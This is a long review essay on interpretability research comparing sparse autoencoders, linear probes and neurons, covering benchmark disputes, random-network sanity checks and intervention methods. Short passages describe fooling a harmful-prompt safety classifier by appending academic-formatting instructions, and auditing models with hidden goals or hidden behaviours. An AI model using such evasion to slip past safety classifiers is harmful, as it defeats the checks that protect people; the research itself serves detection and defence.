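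Marks also objected to counting the linear probe as interpretability. Someone who uses a probe only to sort prompts never examines the direction it has learned. If such a probe beats SAEs, the task didn't need interpretability, and the result counts against the whole field, not just SAEs. He did accept some evidence against SAEs in particular, such as poor reconstruction. He also distinguished baselines that involve interpretability from those that don't. In an exercise where investigators looked for a model's hidden goal, searching the training data by meaning worked well, so interpretability was less necessary than he had thought. But when researchers examine what a linear probe responds to and find a flaw in their data, they are arguably doing interpretability, and the probe's success favors another interpretability method over SAEs.

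Nanda replied that if SAEs are justified by their usefulness, they should work on tasks people care about, and detecting harmful intent is one. He cared most about the size of the gap. He would have been happy with an SAE that came close, but a large gap suggested that it had not found the right concepts, either because it was a poor SAE or because harmful intent isn't a concept the model has. He also repeated that this experiment was only one of many reasons he changed his mind.

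A ratio makes the disagreement more precise. Let $G$ be the hypothesis that an SAE has found roughly the right concepts, and $D$ a defeat by a linear probe. The defeat multiplies the odds on $G$ by

$$\frac{P(D \mid G)}{P(D \mid \text{not } G)}$$

If Marks is right, sparse probes would often lose even with a perfect SAE, so a defeat is about as likely with a good SAE as with a bad one and changes the odds little. If Nanda is right, a good SAE would rarely lose by a wide margin, so such a loss should considerably lower the odds that the SAE is good. Several weak results can also add up. Four independent defeats that each multiply the odds by 0.7 cut them to about a quarter of their original value. But if all four have the same cause, such as tasks that all favoured methods trained on labelled examples, together they provide little more evidence than one defeat.

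Nanda agreed that his team could have chosen much better tasks, and asked for suggestions. He also thought that most of the impressive uses of SAEs were in discovery. Marks accepted that people who had hoped for an exhaustive and highly accurate account of a model's computation probably had "a big update to make". He had been treating SAEs as a fancy kind of clustering, loosely tied to the model's mechanisms. He also shared the premise behind Google DeepMind's tests, that if interpretability will ever be useful, rough interpretability should be useful already. One researcher who had worked on the team's first experiments agreed with most of Marks's argument and had become less optimistic about interpretability in general.

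### Detection with labelled examples

The broadest evidence comes from Kantamneni and colleagues, who collected 113 datasets, each for a yes-or-no question such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last token of each text, and repeated the main experiments on a Llama model. For the SAE probes, they used the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes. They compared the SAE probes with five standard methods, including logistic regression (a linear probe) and small neural networks.

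Anyone who tries enough SAEs will find one that beats the standard methods on a given dataset by luck. To guard against this, the researchers used a test they call the "quiver of arrows". For each dataset, they chose the method that did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. They did this once with only the standard methods to choose from, and again with SAE probes included. If SAE probes added anything to the standard methods, including them should have raised the average test score.

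Including SAE probes among the methods to choose from lowered the score slightly. They scored highest on the validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, but choosing them didn't improve results on the test data. The researchers then cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class rare, and flipped up to half the labels, expecting SAEs to help in these conditions. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of them.

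They also often did worse than logistic regression on eight datasets with altered test texts. For one of these, a single latent detected the phrase "living room" in English texts with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the texts into French, its score fell to 0.64 because the latent did not respond to the French phrase at all. This shows that the latent stood for an English phrase and not for living rooms in general. That finding is more informative than the loss to logistic regression, and it would be true whether or not a linear probe did better.

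Anthropic had earlier found a slight advantage for SAEs. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise harmful prompts about bioweapons, using each SAE latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt (max-pooling). On synthetic test prompts, these did as well as or slightly better than classifiers trained on ordinary activations, but on a human dataset they did slightly worse. Their advantage was clearest on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64, where the SAE-based classifier had an AUROC of 0.96, against 0.90 for ordinary activations. This SAE was trained mostly on biology text, which may be why it worked better on translated prompts than the "living room" latent did.

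Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that the baseline had been too weak. Bricken and colleagues had also max-pooled the ordinary activations, taking the highest value of each number separately. But a single number in an activation seldom means anything by itself, so this loses information. A better baseline learns which tokens to pay attention to and reads the activations there. On 60 of their datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues measured how often SAE probes won:

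| SAE probes | Baselines | SAE wins |
|---|---|---|
| Max-pooled | Last token only | 19.6% |
| Max-pooled or last token | Last token or learned attention | 8.7% |

When SAE probes and the other probes both read only the last token, SAEs had won only 2.2 percent of the time. Most of SAEs' apparent advantage therefore came from reading the whole prompt, which other probes can also do. Anthropic's dataset may still be one of the few on which SAEs are better, but Kantamneni and colleagues couldn't check because they had no access to it.

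These results settle the practical question fairly well for tasks of this kind, but not the dispute about concepts. As Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge in their list of limitations, even the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. This is essentially Marks's argument, and it appears here in a paper whose senior author was Nanda.

A linear probe's better performance also does not show that the probe has found one of the model's concepts. The work on selectivity showed that part of a probe's success comes from what it learns from the labels.

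### Steering a model towards a concept

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods for detecting 500 concepts and for steering two Gemma 2 models towards them. The concepts came from descriptions of SAE latents on Neuronpedia, so each one already had a latent that was supposed to represent it. For steering, another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept ($c$), how relevant it was to the user's instruction ($r$) and how fluent it was ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

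$$s = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f}$$

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a zero on any of the ratings makes the overall score zero. This penalises steering that gets the concept into the answer by turning the rest into nonsense. These are average results across the models and layers tested:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
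| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | Not applicable |

SAEs scored only 0.695 on detection when the latent was chosen by its description. When Wu and colleagues instead used labelled examples to choose a single latent, the score rose to 0.917, most of the way to the linear probe's. In many cases, then, the SAE had a latent that could detect the concept, but the published description pointed to a different one. Wu and colleagues accept that poor descriptions explain at least part of the result. Counting words did nearly as well as the better-chosen latents, because a language model wrote the texts and used words characteristic of the concept. A high detection score on this benchmark is therefore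 weak evidence that a method has found a concept inside the model.

The linear probe, one of the best detectors, was worse than SAEs at steering. A direction that separates two groups of texts doesn't necessarily change the output as intended when added to the activations. So a probe isn't always the better tool, even for a known concept with plenty of labelled examples.

Choosing a different latent also improves SAE steering. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) reports that selecting latents by their effect on the output closes most of the gap between SAEs and the simple methods. It also reports that the texts on which a latent is active are a poor predictor of how well it steers. This would explain why labelled examples helped with detection in AxBench but not with steering.

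Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched latents to the topic tags that users give to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. They kept up to 50 of the best matches for each forum and used them to steer Gemma 2 9B. On several forums, the latents scored about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, though still below prompting. However, they kept only topics for which a latent matched well, while AxBench scored each method on a sample of 500 concepts. This shows that some latents steer well, but not that an SAE will have a good latent for any given topic. They also disagree with Arad and colleagues about the reason, since selecting latents by their effect on the output helped only a little in their own experiments.

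Jørgensen and Hansen consider the comparison with prompting somewhat unfair, since the model was trained to follow instructions. It is fair for someone who only wants the model to write about baseball. But prompting would probably beat even a dictionary of the model's true concepts. In the ratio above, $P(D \mid G)$ is therefore close to 1, so this defeat is almost no evidence about whether the latents are the right ones.

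### Removing dangerous knowledge

Another failure that influenced Nanda was in unlearning, the attempt to remove knowledge from a model. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) used two small Gemma models and multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. This left 172 of 1,273 questions for the older model.

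Setting a relevant latent to zero had no noticeable effect, so they forced it to negative values whenever it became active. In one example, they did this to a latent for evolution and natural selection while the model answered a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. At a value of about −20, the model switched from the correct answer to a wrong one with more than 99 percent confidence, and its predictions on ordinary text hardly got worse.

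To remove more knowledge, Farrell and colleagues changed 10 to 20 latents at once in the newer model. This reduced correct answers about as much as RMU did, a technique that fine-tunes a model to disrupt its activations on dangerous text. The SAE method harmed answers on unrelated subjects more than RMU did, although it seemed to harm the model's predictions on ordinary web text less. The researchers concluded that either SAEs or the way researchers intervene with them would have to change a lot for the method to succeed.

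They also ran a control that tested the role of the concepts more directly. They kept the biology latents as the trigger but pushed the activations in the direction of randomly chosen latents. This worked much worse in the newer model, which suggests that the biology directions mattered there. It worked just as well in the older model, so a large disturbance at the right moment may have been enough to spoil the answers. Comparing the method only with RMU could not have revealed this difference between the models.

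The winning method may not have removed the knowledge either. After RMU, the older model answered "A" to 62 percent of the questions. Farrell and colleagues also cite work in which Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai recovered much of the supposedly lost knowledge by removing a single direction from the activations. Shone and Dunlap later examined models that other researchers had trained to forget material about cyberattacks. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge, and they used individual neurons to help explain how. A method can therefore get the best score without removing the knowledge, and interpretability may be needed to detect this.

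### When nobody knows what to look for

In all these tests, someone had chosen the target in advance. Nanda thought SAEs were most promising for finding things nobody had asked about, but Marks was unsure whether interpretability is useful for discovering misleading patterns in training data. The evidence on discovery favours SAEs more than these tests do, but it includes few fair comparisons.

Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs to find flaws in two of their own datasets. One contains English sentences that people had labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A latent that seemed to respond to bad grammar often conflicted with the labels, and inspection showed that the labels were often wrong in these cases. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, the result differed from the label for a quarter of them. The other dataset mixed human and AI-written texts. One of the best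 latents for telling them apart responded mainly to punctuation, which worked because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts more often ended in a space.

The researchers then showed that logistic regression could have revealed both flaws. It also marked the mislabelled sentences as ungrammatical. For the AI texts, they ran the classifier over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, and it responded most strongly to punctuation. In both cases, however, they already knew about the flaw, and a strong response to punctuation is easier to recognise as a sign of faulty data once the fault is known. The experiment shows that the information was available without an SAE, but not that a researcher with only a linear probe would have noticed it.

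In the grammar case, the single SAE latent was still considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences, perhaps because logistic regression had learned from the faulty labels, while the SAE had trained without labels.

Bricken and colleagues used one discovery to predict a failure. One of their latents responded to instructions about academic formatting, and the classifier had learned to associate it with harmless prompts. They wrote three formatting instructions, including a request for an abstract and keywords, and added each to the end of 300 harmful prompts. Almost all of the 900 altered prompts passed as harmless, even with the classifier trained on ordinary activations.

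For comparison, Bricken and colleagues looked for weaknesses without the SAE, using the individual numbers in the activation that had the most weight in the classifier. This led them to polite endings such as "Thanks so much for your help!", which fooled the classifiers far less often. The SAE was clearly better, but the baseline was weak for the same reason as before, since single numbers in an activation seldom mean much. They did not run the whole classifier over ordinary text and read the passages with the highest scores, as Kantamneni and colleagues later did.

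Later work at Anthropic suggests that the advantage in discovery may not be unique to SAEs. Natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences, also learn without labels. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who include Kantamneni and Marks, report that AI agents using these autoencoders did better than baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. Shone and Dunlap found that ordinary neurons, which need no extra training, helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

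Neurons are an especially awkward baseline for SAEs, which originally appealed to researchers because neurons seemed too hard to interpret. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that neurons in multilayer perceptrons describe a model as sparsely as SAEs do. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) sampled what neurons add to the model's activations and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of cases or fewer. If neurons can do the same job, SAEs are less valuable, but interpretability loses nothing. By Marks's reasoning, this kind of defeat should count against SAEs in particular.

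### Known concepts without labelled examples

A popular summary of this evidence is that SAEs are for discovery and probes are for known concepts. This fits the detection results well, apart from the slight advantage Anthropic found for SAEs, but AxBench shows that it doesn't extend to steering. It also leaves out cases where people know what they want to detect or remove but have no labelled examples.

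Marks thinks these cases matter most. He guessed that about 35 percent of interpretability's expected value comes from finding problems nobody anticipated, and that more comes from controlling what a model's reasoning depends on when the available data can't isolate the unwanted part. Suppose a model always gives the answer its human supervisor believes, and the supervisor is right about every training example. Researchers can't use those examples to train a probe that separates "what is true" from "what the human thinks is true".

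Marks had worked on a small example of this, a classifier that predicted people's professions from their biographies but relied partly on gender. His team found the latents related to gender by reading their descriptions and removed them, without needing any examples that separated gender from profession. Later, someone found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks acknowledged that the task was easier than he had thought and that he was now less confident the method would work on harder ones. Another participant doubted that the problem would arise much in practice, since people could put the same effort into collecting better data.

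Marks considered this use of human judgement a fair test of SAEs, unlike a probe that reads a few latents. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar on three of their altered datasets, with a language model in place of the human. The model ranked eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were, and the researchers kept only the best. This raised AUROC by 0.024 on one dataset and 0.052 on another, but on the third the probe needed all eight. Both gains were small compared with the drop the altered texts had caused.

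Shone and Dunlap built detectors from neurons. An AI agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons based on the texts that activate them and what they add to the output, so the detectors needed no labelled examples. They generally beat keyword and similarity search, which is the relevant comparison because those methods don't need labelled examples either. They usually lost to trained classifiers, but that result shows the value of labels and matters only to someone who has them. Steering models with the neurons also worked about as well as trained methods did.

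### Experiments that could settle the dispute

Researchers could estimate $P(D \mid G)$ directly in a model whose true features they know, such as the small models trained on board games that Kantamneni and colleagues suggest. They could train sparse probes on the true features and linear probes on the ordinary activations, then compare the two under the same difficult conditions as before. If the sparse probes still lost, Marks would be right that this type of experiment can't distinguish a good SAE from a bad one. If the sparse probes won clearly, the defeats of real SAEs would be good evidence that those SAEs had missed important concepts. The result might not apply to chatbots, because "harmful intent" could be a much looser combination of concepts than anything in a board game.

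Research on discovery still lacks a blind experiment, in which separate teams would receive the same flawed datasets without being told what the flaws were. One team would have an SAE, another a linear probe and the texts on which it scores highest, and a third only the data and a good search tool. The organisers would count the real flaws and false leads that each team reported in the same number of hours. If the team with the linear probe did as well as the team with the SAE, that would remove one of the best remaining arguments for SAEs. If the team with only a search tool did as well as the other two, that would also weaken the argument for using interpretability on this task.

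## Whether striking structure can mislead

If sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are mainly good for discovery, a lot depends on whether people can trust the patterns they see when they read the texts that activate a latent. Olah and Jermyn think a detailed enough pattern can show that something is there without a formal comparison. Two research groups have tested this idea by randomizing the network, or part of the SAE, and checking whether readable patterns still appear. In October 2026, a researcher who had helped find one of the field's best-known patterns announced that he had misread it.

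### Readable latents in random networks

An SAE can have tens of thousands of latents, so researchers usually have a language model describe each one and then score the description. For example, a latent that is active on "Monday", "Friday" and the other weekdays might be described as "days of the week". In detection scoring, a model uses the description to pick out the passages that activate the latent. In fuzzing, some words in the passages are marked, and the model judges whether they are the words that activate the latent. In simulation, which takes more compute, the model predicts how active the latent will be on every token, and the score depends on how well the predictions correlate with the real activity.

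Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied such scores to networks with random weights. They trained SAEs on models from Pythia, an open family of language models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several random versions of each. One version was the model before training. For others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average and spread, either keeping or replacing the vectors that represent each token at the input. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh noise in place of every token, so that "Monday" produced a different input each time it occurred.

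The control's fuzzing scores were close to chance. The random networks scored much closer to the trained model than to the control, and at the largest model size their scores overlapped with the trained model's. Reconstruction measures followed broadly the same pattern. The gap between trained and random was wider in the smallest models. This fits *Towards Monosemanticity*, in which Anthropic found that description scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Anyone who relied on that check would have trusted the scores on larger models, where they are worse at separating trained models from random ones.

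The control suggests that this happens because a random network still receives the same input vector every time "Monday" occurs, so its activations on that word resemble each other. An SAE can devote a latent to those activations, and a language model's description of the latent as "the word Monday" will predict its activity almost perfectly. The pattern is real but comes from the text. Heap and colleagues also considered that random layers might add some sparse structure of their own. They used toy models to show that both explanations are plausible, but did not determine the cause.

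They had expected the random networks to produce simpler latents, and to check this they measured how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of the latent's activity, over its strongest examples, that falls on token $t$. A latent that responds only to "Monday" has $H = 0$, and one that responds equally to all seven days of the week has $H \approx 2.8$. In the trained models $H$ rose in later layers, as expected if later latents stand for more abstract things. In the random networks $H$ tended to be lower and did not rise in this way. The description scores did not reflect this difference, and they may even be higher for simple latents, since a latent for the word "Monday" is easier to describe than one for sarcasm.

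Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score doesn't show that an SAE has found anything the network learned. They still think that some latents in trained models clearly reflect learned computation. They also think that an SAE may describe a random network correctly, because passing words along in recognisable form is a simple computation. They want researchers to compare with random networks routinely and to measure how abstract the latents are.

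### Known features and random dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, got around the missing answer key by making one. They generated artificial activations of 100 numbers each by adding together about 20 directions from a list of 3,200 random ones. Then they trained four leading types of SAE on this data. Each had 3,200 latents with about 20 active at a time, so the settings matched the truth. They measured reconstruction by explained variance:

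$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

where $h$ is an activation, $\hat h$ the SAE's reconstruction and $\bar h$ the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. To measure recovery, they compared each true direction with the closest latent by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

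When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE types reached an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of the features. For one, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a similarity above 0.8. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9 percent. It allows a fixed number of active latents for each activation, and Korznikov and colleagues think this strict limit left less room for a different solution. Heap and colleagues also mostly used TopK SAEs, so their result probably isn't due to a particularly weak type of SAE.

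In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four SAE types now reached an explained variance of 0.71, but TopK recovered only 43 percent of the features and the others 7 to 9 percent. They found almost only the most common ones. Reconstruction can be good despite poor recovery partly because, with these frequencies, the most common 9 percent of features supply nearly 60 percent of all the activity. The SAEs would probably miss rare features, and a safety researcher may well be looking for something rare, such as deliberate deception.

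The artificial data may be harder for SAEs than a language model's activations. It has 20 active features in 100 dimensions, while the researchers' SAEs for Gemma 2 2B used 80 to 320 active latents in 2,304 dimensions, which suggests that the model's activations have fewer active features per dimension. The percentages are therefore not estimates of how many features SAEs miss in language models, but they show that an SAE can reach an explained variance of 0.71 while missing more than nine tenths of the features.

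For real activations, from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with partly random ones. In one baseline, the decoder's directions stayed at their random starting values and only the rest of the SAE learned. In another, the encoder stayed random, which largely fixed in advance the contexts that would activate each latent. A third, "soft-frozen" baseline let each decoder direction move, as long as its similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or higher. These are the scores that the researchers highlight:

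| Test | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted edits to the model's knowledge | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The soft-frozen baseline still has plenty of room to learn. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can reach 0.6 with a feature that was perpendicular to that starting point, whereas two random directions in Gemma typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A good score for this baseline is therefore weaker evidence against SAEs than a good score for completely fixed directions. Still, if the fully trained SAE had found the model's true features and the baseline had only partly recovered them, the tests should have shown a larger difference.

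The last two rows of the table go beyond readability to cover a practical task (probing) and an intervention (editing). Neither clearly separated the trained SAE from the partly random one, so task and intervention scores need a random baseline just as description scores do.

### How far the defence of qualitative work goes

Olah and Jermyn's essay suggests a reply, since it warns researchers not to trust a summary statistic, such as an average description score, before looking closely at the data behind it. Someone who read the random networks' latents would notice that many respond to a single word and wouldn't announce a discovery. The measurements of $H$ support this, since they showed a difference that the averages had hidden. Olah and Jermyn also require that a striking pattern could not have come from another source. Here it could have come from the text, much as the structure in a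 saliency map can come from the picture.

This reply covers the averages well but doesn't cover a simple latent in a trained model. If such a latent responds to "Monday", a reader can't tell from its examples alone whether training contributed to it. The reader also has to know what patterns text can produce by itself. Hooke could trust his microscope because people understood lenses fairly well. Nobody understood SAEs comparably well, and the change between small and large Pythia models shows how easily experience with one network can mislead researchers about another. Ruling out other sources of structure therefore often requires the kind of comparison that striking structure was supposed to make unnecessary.

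Patterns that less directly reflect the input text are less likely to mislead. In the "rabbit" couplet, units for the planned rhyme were active on a line break, when the text so far contained neither "rabbit" nor "habit". A random network's activations on that line break might also carry traces of "grab it", because random attention still mixes information from earlier words. But a random network can't write a rhyming second line, so it has no planning behaviour that changing those units could redirect. The couplet is stronger evidence than a readable latent mainly because its units are linked to what the model writes.

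### The cat, the car and the dogs

Comparing a trained network with a random one can show that a pattern comes from training, but not what the pattern means. A dispute that began in October 2026 is about the meaning of the evidence that led many researchers to use SAEs.

In 2019, Nick Cammarata and Chris Olah, who later co-wrote the essay on qualitative research, were studying InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. They also found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons. They interpreted this as superposition, and thought the network was storing the car feature in those neurons so that later layers could recover it.

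In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by Goodfire, Cammarata now argues that both examples were misread. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, he thinks the neuron detected a V shape common to cats and cars. As for the circuit, he writes that no later neuron reads the supposedly hidden combination. He says it was the only such circuit he ever saw, and he knows of no other published example.

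Cammarata's best evidence is an experiment on the whole network. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. He retrained the network with newer design features that help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same, and now finds 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He reports that neurons in the smallest versions covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for cars in general where a larger network had several for different kinds of car. If a shortage of neurons forced networks to represent unrelated things with the same neuron, the smallest versions should have had the most neurons that mixed unrelated things.

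Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron first detects one thing, then comes to detect others, each related to the one before. In his example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its triggers had nothing in common.

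Cammarata extends the argument to language models. In 2023, the median neuron in Anthropic's one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In preliminary work on the open model Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues estimate that about 90 percent of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. He warns that these numbers depend on how much weak activity is counted and on what counts as one job, and he calls his essay a working hypothesis.

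Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it gains if customers believe models are understandable. During talks about a possible acquisition or partnership, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. This commercial interest is a reason to give more weight to measurements that outsiders can repeat, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

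### Measurements on neurons

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, provides some of those measurements. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small perceptrons ("experts") and a router sends every token to a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of expert neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction error (loss) by only 2.9 percent. The paper also reports that most neurons have a single role or one that matters far more than the rest, though some are genuinely polysemantic.

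AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron's role. Using the description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This is a form of detection scoring, and random text makes the test easy. Passages that activate a Colorado neuron are easier to tell from random text than from passages that activate a neuron for Utah or ski resorts. Given Heap and colleagues' results, a high detection score is also weak evidence that a neuron is a natural unit of the model.

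In a more demanding test, Tigges and colleagues deleted a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and substituted the activity that a judge model had guessed from a description of the neuron. For strong activations, this repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage. A random network could not pass this test, because it has no good predictions to damage. The paper also includes baselines that use random directions in place of neurons. Such baselines matter for Goodfire's claim, because if random directions had equally tidy roles, the tidiness would come from the text or the method and not from the neurons.

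*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), posted by a group under the name inneratom-ai, tested how far the sparsity result extends. It measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share kept fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number kept rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Goodfire's figure of 7.8 percent kept leaves out a "shared expert" that processes every token. Including it raises the figure to about 18 percent of the model's active neurons under Goodfire's rule.

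Cammarata could still be right, since 286,000 neurons could each have a clear function, but these results make that less encouraging for anyone who hopes to follow a large model's computation by reading its neurons. inneratom-ai also found that in two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the router sorts tokens. When they sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method, the neurons looked almost as selective. They haven't run this check on the model Goodfire used.

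Some support for neurons comes from outside Goodfire. In January, nine months before the essay, Arora and colleagues found that neurons were as sparse a basis as SAEs. In November, Shone and Dunlap tested three common objections on open models: that a neuron responds to unrelated inputs, that representations change from layer to layer, and that facts are spread over many neurons. They looked at what a neuron adds to the running activation as well as what activates it. For this they used the J-lens, which builds on a technique from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) for finding the concepts a model is ready to put into words.

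One neuron in a Llama model is active on a prompt about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and on another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron adds "John" in both cases, though the inputs look unrelated. An automatic description of its inputs didn't mention the name. Shone and Dunlap rarely found a neuron in their samples that added two unrelated concepts at once. Neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning when they moved them to most other layers. Facts were spread out, and making a model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for related concepts. A tool that translates activity into words may still miss anything that doesn't have a name.

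*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an image network from 2012, neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Cammarata could answer that older designs produce messier layers, as he found in InceptionV1, but then the conclusion that networks are "already clean" would apply only to some networks.

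### What would remain of superposition

Even if each neuron turns out to respond to a single feature, superposition could still exist elsewhere in a model. Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, and *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three ways this can happen. In one, a layer has two neurons and stores two features as the directions $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. The first neuron responds to both features, but this isn't superposition because the directions are perpendicular and there are no more features than neurons.

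In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the running activation that passes from layer to layer, where the need for compression is greater. She doesn't expect it in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If she is right, Cammarata's main point about neurons could hold and SAEs could still be useful, since researchers often train them on the running activation.

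The essay also drew scepticism about what tidy neurons would achieve. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch, and that Nanda finds it interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models. His figure and Cammarata's 90 percent can both be roughly right, because knowing each neuron's main function still leaves most of what the billions of connections between neurons compute unexplained. Cammarata says it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

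### Which standard would have caught the mistake

If Cammarata is right about the cat and the car, the original observation that the neuron responded to both was accurate, and only the explanation was wrong. A comparison with random weights would not have exposed the mistake, because the network had learned the pattern under either explanation. The researchers needed an input that would activate the neuron under one explanation but not the other, as Lee and colleagues recommend for the neuron that might respond to doctors or to men. They could have started with a picture of a V shape with no cat or car in it.

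Anthropic's current practice of testing diagrams by intervention should have helped with the dog circuit. If later neurons use the car signal in the dog neurons, removing that signal should weaken the network's later response to cars. Google DeepMind's standard would have been less direct. Comparing SAEs with neurons on the same task could have shown that the SAEs were unnecessary, without explaining why anyone had thought they were needed.

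The larger mistake was to generalise from so little evidence. The dog circuit was at most an existence proof, which is how Lindsey and colleagues present their own case studies. Yet Cammarata says such examples convinced much of the field, himself included, that networks pack concepts arbitrarily. He changed his mind only after months of looking at neurons, the kind of work Olah and Jermyn recommend.

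The new reading also has a weakness, because someone looking for a common theme can find one in many pairs of things. A theme such as a V shape or the name John is obvious only once it has been found. Researchers could test this by mixing real neurons with fakes, each made by combining the top examples of two unrelated neurons. People who don't know which are which would then decide whether each has one main job. If they found one job in most of the fakes too, the 90 percent figure would mean very little. inneratom-ai has announced but not yet published a labelling study of that figure.

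## What an intervention proves

Academic researchers, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all trust interventions more than correlations. If researchers change an activation and the model's answer changes, that activation can affect the answer. But they usually want to know what the activation does when nobody interferes with it, and the three groups differ on how much an intervention reveals about that. Academic researchers have developed formal tests for circuits. Anthropic looks for the specific changes it predicts from its diagrams, and Google DeepMind prefers changes that people can verify without knowing what a latent is.

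### Ablation, patching and steering

Much of the academic debate concerns one small behaviour, called indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 144 attention heads, completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary". The model gives each possible next word a score, called a logit, which it converts into a probability. On such sentences, the logit for the right name is on average 3.56 higher than the logit for the wrong one.

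In an ablation, a researcher runs the model on the sentence, overwrites the output of one head, and measures how much the lead of "Mary" falls. The simplest replacement is zero, but later layers may depend on the head's usual output, so zeros can disrupt processing unrelated to names. Wang and colleagues used the head's average output over similar sentences with three unrelated names. This removes information about which name occurs twice but keeps what all the sentences share, such as the fact that a name should come next.

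Patching replaces an activation with its value from a run on another prompt, instead of with an average. Noising copies an activation from an altered prompt into a run on the original, which shows which components the right answer depends on. Denoising copies in the other direction and shows which components are enough to bring the right answer back. In path patching, the copied value reaches only certain later components, so the researcher can test a single connection.

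In steering, the researcher chooses both the direction and the strength of the change, so the activations can end up far from anything the model produces by itself.

Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads by path patching backwards from the output. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this to turn attention away from "John", and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

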